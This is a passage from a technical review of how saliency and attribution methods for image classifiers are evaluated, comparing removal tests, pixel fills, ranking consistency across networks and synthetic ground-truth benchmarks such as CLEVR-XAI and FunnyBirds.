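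The reply is reasonable, but it implies that hiding the mask isn't enough, because an undetectable fill may still add misleading content. It also doesn't explain the neighbour fill's result on Food-101, since a weighted average can't create new patterns.

The GAN probably did poorly partly because the methods' scores were so close under it. With half the pixels removed in MoRF, the original network's accuracies for Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, both with SmoothGrad, differed by 19 points under the neighbour fill and by 3 under the GAN. A fill that restores much of what the evaluator removed reduces the differences between the methods' scores.

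### Twenty-six cases

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) tested eight attribution methods on a wider range of images and networks. The methods were gradient saliency, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, DeepLIFT, LRP, Deconvolution (an older relative of Guided Backpropagation) and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM's coarse map with the fine detail of Guided Backpropagation.

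The Meta-Rank benchmark uses ImageNet, Food-101, Places-365 (photographs of scenes such as beaches and offices) and NWPU-RESISC45 (aerial and satellite scenes). It combines six convolutional networks with these datasets in 13 pairings and runs each pairing in both removal orders, which gives 26 cases. It does not retrain the networks, and it ranks attribution methods by the area under the accuracy curve.

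Duan and colleagues call a correlation strong if it is above 0.8, moderate from 0.6 to 0.8, and weak below that. They took three networks that they had run on three of the datasets and changed one thing at a time:

| What changed | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Order of removal | 9 | 0 |

Only two correlations between networks were strong. Both were between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on Food-101, one for each removal order. In other comparisons, the rankings changed a lot. In MoRF on ImageNet, LRP came last on Inception-v4 but did much better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Guided Backpropagation did very well in MoRF with VGG-19 on ImageNet but came third from last with the same type of network on Food-101.

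The threshold of 0.8 is strict. If the best of eight methods fell to fifth place and the others kept their order, the correlation would be 0.76, which counts as moderate. But the benchmark would have a different top method, which is the result most people look up.

The rankings were much steadier during training. Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 at four points while it learned to classify the aerial scenes. The rankings after 100 and 150 passes through the training data were almost the same as after 200, and even those after 50 passes were close. Two other pairings gave similar results. The disagreement between networks is therefore unlikely to be random error in the test. A stricter check would be to retrain the same network from new random weights, because versions saved from a single run share much of their training.

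If the best attribution method depends on the network, even a perfect test would give stable rankings that differ between networks, so low correlations between networks wouldn't count against it. This explanation works less well for the disagreement between MoRF and LeRF on the same network and images, although the two orders can legitimately differ when one favours necessary pixels and the other sufficient ones.

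### Pooling the cases into one leaderboard

Duan and colleagues respond to the disagreement by combining all 26 rankings. For each pair of methods $p$ and $q$, they find the share of cases $P$ in which $p$ ranks above $q$. They turn it into log odds and set this equal to the difference between the two methods' scores, $\kappa_p$ and $\kappa_q$:

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Eight methods form 28 pairs, and each pair gives one equation. Eight scores usually can't satisfy all 28 equations exactly, so the scores are a best fit. With the standard least-squares fit and scores that add up to zero, each method's score is the sum of its log odds against the others, divided by the number of methods.

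In an invented example with three methods, A beats B in 20 of 26 cases and C in 22, and B and C split their 26 cases evenly. The log odds are 1.20 for A over B, 1.70 for A over C and 0 for B over C. The scores are 0.97 for A, −0.40 for B and −0.57 for C. B ranks above C only because it loses to A less often, so removing A from the benchmark would leave B and C tied.

The published leaderboard is:

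| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times Input | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Gradient saliency | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

Gradient times Input leads Integrated Gradients by 0.25 at the top, which corresponds to beating it in about 56% of cases, or 15 of 26. That is a weak reason to prefer Gradient times Input for any particular network.

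One advantage of pooling ranks rather than raw scores is that the methods are ranked within each case, so raw scores aren't compared across networks. Hesse and colleagues point out that a removal score depends directly on the network's output, so it can change just because the network tends to be more or less confident.

The choice of cases still affects the result. Ten of the 26 use aerial scenes and only four use Places-365. The formula also divides by zero if one method beats another in every case, so the evaluator needs an extra rule.

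Duan and colleagues hope that a varied set of cases will neutralise the bias from masking pixels. That works only if the bias differs from case to case. The top three methods all explicitly or in effect use a reference that is usually zero. If masked pixels are also filled with zero, these methods could benefit from the match in all 26 cases.

### ROAD on four of the cases

Duan and colleagues tested whether ROAD could restore agreement by running it on a ResNet-18 with aerial scenes and on an Inception-v4 with Food-101, each in both removal orders. This gave four rankings, and none of the six correlations between pairs of them was strong. They concluded that ROAD does no better than ordinary removal when the models and datasets are more varied.

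Four cases are few for such a general conclusion. Rong and colleagues set out to improve agreement between removal orders, and only two of the six comparisons test this by changing the order while keeping the network and the images fixed. The other four change the network and the dataset together, and Rong and colleagues never claimed that those rankings would match. ROAD's correlation of 0.58 on CIFAR-10 would count as weak on this scale, so the absence of strong correlations doesn't contradict the original result.

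The results for individual methods weaken the case for agreement more than the correlations do. The supplement to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* reports that, on Food-101, LRP was the best of the eight methods in MoRF and the worst in LeRF. For several methods, including Integrated Gradients, Gradient times Input and DeepLIFT, accuracy fell faster when ROAD removed the least relevant pixels than when it removed the most relevant, so taken at face value, their maps ranked the pixels backwards.

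Duan and colleagues treat this as an error in ROAD, but that assumes the maps were good, which the test was meant to determine. Still, the same three methods lead the Meta-Rank leaderboard, so the rankings from ordinary removal and ROAD differ by more than a few swaps between closely ranked methods. At least one of the tests must be measuring the quality of these three methods poorly.

ROAD was also slow in this setting, taking hours compared with about half a minute per method on CIFAR-10. When 90% of the pixels are removed, the neighbour fill requires solving about 45,000 equations for a 224 by 224 image, compared with 922 for a CIFAR-10 image.

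### Satellite scenes

Satellite images make the choice of fill harder. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, point out that these images often contain measurements outside visible light, and zero may never occur in some of these bands. Black patches can have odd effects even in ordinary colour images. In an example from the paper, covering part of a field with a black rectangle raised the network's probability for "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99, and the probability was still 0.38 when most of the image was black.

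Many classes also cover most of the scene. If a field fills the picture, removing its most relevant tenth leaves plenty of field, and the output hardly changes even if the map is faithful. Klotz and colleagues did not test the neighbour fill, which would probably keep values within each band's normal range but would replace the missing field with more field.

They did compare four versions of a test that removes whole segments in order of their average score. They measured each version's reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. A version scores well if its results stay the same when slight noise leaves the network's prediction unchanged, and respond when a larger disturbance changes the prediction. On BigEarthNet, a collection of European satellite images, they found:

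| Fill and order | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Mean, LeRF | 0.75 |
| Mean, MoRF | 0.64 |
| Black, MoRF | 0.61 |
| Uniform random values, MoRF | 0.58 |

Changing the order made a larger difference than changing the fill. The table has no LeRF test with black or random values, so it can't show whether LeRF is better with every fill. It also doesn't show whether the two orders rank attribution methods alike.

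The top method in the segment test also changed with the dataset. DeepLIFT came first on BigEarthNet, Occlusion on a second dataset and Grad-CAM on a third. All five methods scored between 0.65 and 0.68 on the second dataset, so Occlusion's first place there is weak evidence that it is the better method.

### Networks that depend less on the fill

Many of the problems with filling in removed pixels may be specific to convolutional networks. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that replacing pixels can bias ResNets with various fills. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, so an evaluator can leave patches out instead of filling them in.

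Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, found a similar contrast with a new kind of fill. They use the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint the network's second-choice class into the patches the map ranks as most relevant, then check whether the prediction changes to that class. If it does, the map scores higher the more of the evidence for the new class lies in the repainted region or was already there.

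On three convolutional networks, tests that deleted pixels, blurred them or replaced them with the mean all ranked SmoothGrad first, while the new test favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad ranked first because it scatters its high scores, and scattered alterations confuse these networks whatever the pixels contain. They also measured how well each test separated real maps from random ones (higher is better). Mean replacement scored 0.07 to 0.22 on the convolutional networks but 0.54 on a vision transformer, close to the new test's 0.57.

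This is good evidence that the fill matters less for that transformer, but less clear evidence that Grad-CAM's attributions are the best. The generator can't repaint isolated pixels well, so the test first reduces every map to patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which removes the fine detail in SmoothGrad's maps but affects Grad-CAM's little. The test also covers only classes that Stable Diffusion can draw recognisably, 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 for the ResNet. It has no LeRF version, so it can't show whether a realistic fill makes the two removal orders agree.

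On a vision transformer, the two removal orders can agree even with a very crude fill. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) set the 196 patches of each image to zero one by one and compared four methods. Both orders gave the same ranking on a two-class selection from the VOC photographs, and on ImageNet they only swapped the top two methods. With four methods, that much agreement could easily arise by chance. A more elaborate fill doesn't guarantee agreement, since ROAD's rankings on ViT-B/16 conflict even with the neighbour fill.

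Another response is to drop the fixed order of removal. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) compares groups of pixels with different scores and checks whether their effects on the prediction differ accordingly. This test avoids the conflict between MoRF and LeRF but doesn't explain it.

The breast MRI study of September 2026, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared four ways of removing patches from a transformer's input. Three filled the patches, either with extreme black or extreme white values that never occur in the scans, or with the darkest value in each scan. The fourth needed no fill because it blocked the transformer's attention to the patches. The transformer classified scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and was right on 57% of 116 test scans. The table shows the area under the MoRF curve, where lower is better. Grad-SAM weights the transformer's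 attention by gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

| Method | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

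The best attribution method beat random removal by only 0.009 when the removed patches were blacked out, compared with 0.176 when attention to them was blocked. Blacking out patches did so much damage anywhere in the image that it hardly mattered which ones were chosen.

The order of the methods in this table barely changes with the type of removal, although the study stresses that the ranking depends on it. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM swap places, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column. Better removal mainly made existing differences easier to see. Grad-CAM's score changed much more when the researchers averaged its maps over the three classes to compare it fairly with methods that ignore the class. It worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, falling behind the network's plain last-layer attention at 0.407.

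The study also ran insertion with attention blocked, which is LeRF in reverse. This method needs no fill, so there is none to leak the mask or add false content. Across the six gradient-based methods, the insertion and deletion rankings still correlated at only about 0.6, about the same as with the neighbour fill on CIFAR-10. Grad-SAM was third in deletion and last in insertion. Several middle scores were too close to separate with so few scans, so some of the remaining disagreement may be due to chance.

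## Whether agreement shows that a ranking is right

Rong and colleagues judged their fill largely by whether different removal tests agreed once they used it. Agreement is evidence that a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives stable results. To be valid, the measure must also capture what it is meant to, which here is faithfulness. Fresz, Loercher and Huber explain in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

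A test that ignored the maps and always returned the same list, with Grad-CAM first, would rank the methods identically on every image, so its Krippendorff's alpha would be 1. Its MoRF and LeRF rankings would also agree perfectly, as would its rankings under any two fills.

Real tests can also agree because they share a bias. Suppose the true faithfulness scores of three methods are 3, 2 and 1, and two tests both add 0, 2 and 4 points, respectively, for how compact the maps are. Both tests then score the methods 3, 4 and 5, so their rankings correlate perfectly but put the worst method first. Removal tests can easily share a bias because researchers usually compare them on the same network, images and maps.

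Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, say that validating a test this way is circular, because it relies on the methods that the test is supposed to evaluate. The choice of methods can also decide the result. In their examples, changing the fill greatly altered the deletion curves of gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients but had much less effect on Grad-CAM's. A researcher who used only smooth maps like Grad-CAM's might conclude that the fill hardly matters.

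### Scenes with known important parts

One way to avoid this circularity is to use images whose makers know which parts matter. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes containing 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders. A network answers questions about each scene, such as what material the small cyan sphere is made of. Each of the 39,761 simple questions concerns a single object, and a good map should concentrate on that object. Because questions about the same scene can have different targets, a map that only traces edges, like the edge detector that did well in one of Tomsett and colleagues' tests, would do badly.

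Their main measure, mass accuracy, is the share of the map's total score that falls on the target object $T$:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} R_i}{\sum_i R_i}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, after a step that makes all scores positive. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. The table shows average mass accuracy for its correct answers.

| Method | All targets | Large targets only |
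|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.43 | 0.77 |

This order conflicts with ROAR's, in which VarGrad and SmoothGrad-squared did far better than every other method and Integrated Gradients did worse than random removal. Here Integrated Gradients beat VarGrad and SmoothGrad, even though Arras and colleagues also tried squared versions of SmoothGrad and reported the best one. The networks and tasks were different, so ROAR's ranking may still be right for ImageNet, but its very large gap between these methods clearly doesn't hold everywhere.

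The benchmark has its own biases. Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by testing them against the same answers they used to score the methods. With the settings that SmoothGrad's inventors recommend, SmoothGrad and VarGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower. The choice of baseline mattered even more, with Integrated Gradients scoring 0.71 when the baseline was the average colour of the training images and only 0.27 when it was black. The floor is grey, so a grey baseline pushes the floor's scores towards zero however the network uses the floor. LRP, which Samek helped invent, had the best score, but its lead over gradient saliency shrank from 0.36 to 0.09 when the target was large.

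Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *FunnyBirds* (2023), come closer to a removal test. They generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To remove a beak, they render the same scene without one, so there is no gap to fill. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so the network has been trained on beakless birds too.

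They remove one part at a time and correlate the drops in the class score with the map's total score for each part, much as IDSDS later did with square patches. They call this correctness. They average it with completeness (whether the map marks the parts that matter and leaves out the rest) and contrastivity (whether it marks different parts for different classes):

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 |
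|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| RISE | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The ranking changed with the network even though the test used no fill and no unfamiliar images. This supports the idea that some of the disagreement between networks in ordinary removal tests is real. Taking absolute values lowered the score of Integrated Gradients, whereas discarding the signs had helped it in ROAR. But the drop came from contrastivity, and completeness rose slightly, so it doesn't show that the unsigned maps were less faithful. All 24 combinations of network and method that Hesse and colleagues tested were weak on correctness.

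### A known object is not known reliance

The maker of a scene knows where the object is, but the network may use something else. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, showed this with a linear model of handwritten digits, for which the exact contribution of every pixel is known. Maps of these contributions scored 100% on the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the digit. Wang and Wang then changed the weights of the top left pixel so that it contributed more than any other pixel to every class. The model's accuracy stayed at 79.51% and its maps were still exact, but their Pointing Game score fell to 0%.

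The example is a slightly unfair test of the Pointing Game, because the altered pixel raises the scores of all ten classes by the same amount and so doesn't affect which class wins. The map accurately explains one class's raw score, but someone asking why the model chose a "7" over a "1" would be right to ignore that pixel. Still, the experiment proves that a box around the object can't be the ground truth for every model.

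Arras and colleagues tried to rule out this problem with questions about colour, which the network can answer only by using the target object. Limiting the test to these questions changed the accuracy of the three best methods by no more than 0.02. They concluded that the network relies mainly on the target object whatever the question. But this check uses the maps to establish which part of the image the network relies on, and the benchmark is supposed to test those maps.

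*FunnyBirds* measures the network's reliance on parts by removing them, so it depends less on assumptions about what the network ought to use, although one component of its completeness score still relies on such an assumption. Several sets of parts can each be enough to identify a species, and that component compares the map with whichever set matches it best. If a beak and tail identify a bird, and so do its wings and feet, a map that highlights the beak and tail gets the maximum score on this component even if the network used the wings and feet.

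Synthetic scenes also lack much of what makes photographs difficult. Hesse and colleagues added real backgrounds and textures, which hardly affected their results because the networks learned to ignore them. But the backgrounds in those pictures were unrelated to the species, whereas in photographs they often help predict it, as with the huskies in the snow.

Fresz and colleagues get closer to natural images by arranging four photographs in a square mosaic, two of which show the class the map is meant to explain. They assume that most of the evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class. Their main measure is the share of positive attribution that falls on those photographs. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it ranked the methods with an alpha of 0.71. The usual threshold is 0.65, which none of Tomsett and colleagues' tests reached. But other measures computed from the same mosaics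 usually ranked the methods differently. Fresz and colleagues also point out that a map could get a perfect score on the main measure by marking a single pixel in a photograph of the right class.

Another outside check is whether maps help people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and a correlation-based metric called µFidelity were all poor predictors of an attribution method's practical usefulness. Agreement among these three metrics alone therefore doesn't show that a method is useful. The metrics could still be valid, since a faithful map may be hard to read.

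### Testing the metrics with small and large disturbances

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, accept that nobody can establish a metric's validity without knowing the right explanations. They note that even datasets with known features may not supply these, for the reason just given. Their tool, MetaQuantus, looks for signs of failure instead:

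1. Disturb the image or the network's weights so slightly that the prediction stays the same. The metric's scores and its ranking of the methods should stay the same too.
2. Disturb them so heavily that the prediction changes. The scores should now change, and in the expected direction.
3. Repeat this several times and combine the results into one number from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

They tested ten metrics on ImageNet with three attribution methods. The first two columns below come from disturbing the weights, and the last combines both kinds of disturbance. Complexity and Sparseness measure only how simple or concentrated a map is.

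| Metric | Ranks unchanged after a slight disturbance | Scores worse after a heavy disturbance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Sparseness | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Complexity | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

Shuffling three methods at random would leave a third of the ranks unchanged on average, so Faithfulness Correlation's ranking was no more stable than chance, even though the disturbance was too small to change the prediction. The metric measures the effect of replacing random sets of pixels, so its own sampling probably causes part of the instability. Whatever the cause, its ranking on a single image is of little use.

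MetaQuantus is better at exposing bad metrics than at confirming good ones. The Complexity metric kept its ranking perfectly and scored higher overall than Faithfulness Correlation, although it doesn't measure faithfulness. Hedström and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only metrics meant to measure the same property. But a removal test that favoured compact maps could still score well on MetaQuantus, because heavy damage to the network would change the maps and therefore the test's scores.

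The reliability scores that Klotz and colleagues reported for satellite images are based on the same two criteria and cover only simple fills. The ImageNet comparison did not include ROAD.

### Maps built to get the best score

Wang and Wang (2024) studied what a map would look like if it were made only to do well in a removal test. Their method, TRACE, divides a photograph into 49 square patches and searches for the best order in which to remove them. It starts with some order, swaps two patches, usually keeps the swap if the score improves, and repeats this 5,000 times.

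No practical search can try every order of removing patches, so TRACE was compared with a limit that no order can beat at any step. This limit was found by using only 16 patches and identifying the most damaging set of each size: the worst single patch, the worst pair, and so on. TRACE came very close to it.

The table shows the LeRF area minus the MoRF area for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where higher is better. The patches are 32 pixels wide.

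| Source of the order | Zero fill | Mean fill | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 31.69 | 32.51 | 33.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 16.24 | 16.22 | 17.38 |
| RISE | 14.52 | 14.57 | 16.01 |
| Gradient saliency | 11.52 | 11.45 | 10.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.28 | 10.51 | 10.04 |

Grad-CAM, the best of eight attribution methods on this network, reached only about half of the possible score. Existing maps may miss much of what the network relies on, or TRACE may have found something other than faithfulness that the test also rewards.

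There is some evidence for the second explanation. When Wang and Wang optimised the removal order for MoRF alone, it did extremely poorly in LeRF. The output also fell quickly when the patches ranked last were removed first, so those patches mattered too. The maps became noisier as the patches got smaller, which suggests that the search was finding gaps that confuse the network. Wang and Wang therefore trust LeRF more than MoRF, prefer the difference between them to either one, and recommend removing large patches.

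The failure in LeRF is weaker evidence than it looks. In the tick-box example, the best MoRF order and the best LeRF order differed even though the test was sound. An attribution method can exploit LeRF too, by having the patches that count against the class removed first.

Wang and Wang's 2022 study shows more directly that scattered gaps distort the score. On VGG-16, removing pixels at random at first lowered the output faster than removing them in Grad-CAM's order. Removing random pixels from within the region that Grad-CAM scored highest lowered it faster than either. Shuffling the order can't add information about the network, so the improvement must come from breaking up the solid block that Grad-CAM would have removed.

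Large patches reduce this problem, and they also make the rankings agree across fills. In Wang and Wang's results, all eight attribution methods kept the same order under the three fills on ResNet-18, and again on GoogLeNet. On AlexNet, however, RISE rose from fifth place to first when the fill changed from zero to the mean.

But the ranking that all three fills support may be wrong. It puts Grad-CAM first and Integrated Gradients seventh, whereas on the invented birds, with the related network ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scored 0.81 and Grad-CAM 0.69. The images differ too much for this to show which ranking is right. However, scoring with patches 32 pixels wide gives no credit for fine detail, which lowers the score of Integrated Gradients far more than that of Grad-CAM. All three fills share that bias, so comparing them can't reveal it.

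Wang and Wang end by asking whether a map that is optimal for a metric is "the desired explanation". It could be for an engineer who wants to know which patches to cover to make a network fail, but it might not be for someone who wants to know why the network recognised the intact photograph.

### Raising alpha by retraining the network

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tried to make rankings more consistent from image to image by changing the network instead of the test. They trained ResNet-50 on both ordinary images and images partly blacked out or blurred, as in removal tests. In some versions they added adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to mislead the network, or used focal loss, a training objective that discourages overconfidence.

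With all three changes, Krippendorff's alpha for 12 attribution methods rose by 0.08 on average over eight metrics and five datasets, but the effect varied widely. On photographs of cars, with altered images and focal loss, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for a metric that masks the important regions but fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for one that masks the unimportant regions. On photographs of birds, the share of images on which RISE beat three similar methods in the deletion test rose from about 60% to more than 80%.

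Gomez and Mouchère compute the maps for the network they retrained, so the new ranking applies to that network. That is fine for someone who plans to use the retrained network and can accept its lower accuracy. On the bird photographs, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 73.9% with altered images and focal loss, and to 70.0% with all three changes. Someone who wants to explain the original network would first need to know that the two networks work alike. For this reason, the IDSDS study compared its network's outputs before and after fine-tuning. Gomez and Mouchère compare accuracy and calibration, but two networks can match on both while relying on different pixels.

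The training may also leak class information through the masks, because the blacked-out regions follow a rough map of the network's own features. Rankings would then become more consistent partly because the network got better at inferring the class from the masks. Gomez and Mouchère leave agreement between different metrics to future work.

### Which fills have faced a known answer

The most direct check would be to run the same removal test with several fills on a network whose correct attributions are known. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, come close to this with medical images. They made an artificial dataset in which every "diseased" image has a healthy version, so the correct map marks only the pixels that differ. Integrated Gradients gives such a map if it uses the healthy version as its baseline,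 and its errors grew as they moved the baseline from the healthy version towards black. They also ran removal tests on a map with no false attributions, using the mean, the midrange and an average healthy image as fills. The results varied with the fill, and they rejected the test.

Their medical examples suggest why simple fills can fail. Some diseases of the gullet show up in pressure recordings as an absence of normal pressure, which the image stores as low values. Filling a region with zeros would leave that sign of disease in place and could add it to healthy regions.

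Retraining has given mixed results in tests where the right answer is known. In Park and colleagues' tests with known weights, GOAR passed and ROAR failed, although GOAR probably favours gradients. In Hooker and colleagues' artificial example, retraining identified the inputs that carried information about the label but missed the others that the original model relied on.

ROAD is usually run without retraining, and in that form it has passed an easier check, in which Domeniconi and colleagues tried it on deliberately useless maps. An evaluation can pass this check and still rank the good methods in the wrong order. Rong and colleagues judged the neighbour fill by how well it hid the mask and how well the rankings agreed, and Blücher and colleagues judged the symmetric relevance gain by how stable its rankings were. Neither study compared its rankings with known attributions.

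Recent papers that introduce attribution methods mostly respond by reporting more scores. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its deletion and insertion results over black, mean and blurred fills. Averaging reduces the effect of one unusual fill, but not of a fault that all three share. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) reports ROAD scores and also measures how well maps find regions people have annotated. Its method, WaFR, had the best ROAD score on ImageNet with ResNet-50 (0.139, against 0.148 for the runner-up; lower is better) and ranked at or near the top for finding annotated regions. The two tests have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two fills. But the annotated images came from other datasets, so the comparison doesn't show whether ROAD's ranking on ImageNet is right.

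The invented birds would allow a fairer test of the fills. An evaluator could render a bird without its beak and record how much the network's score changes. They could then cover the beak in the original picture with the mean colour, the neighbour fill or a diffusion model's output, and see which fill changes the score by the closest amount. The result would apply only to networks trained on such pictures, but it would compare the fills with a picture that actually lacks the beak instead of with each other.
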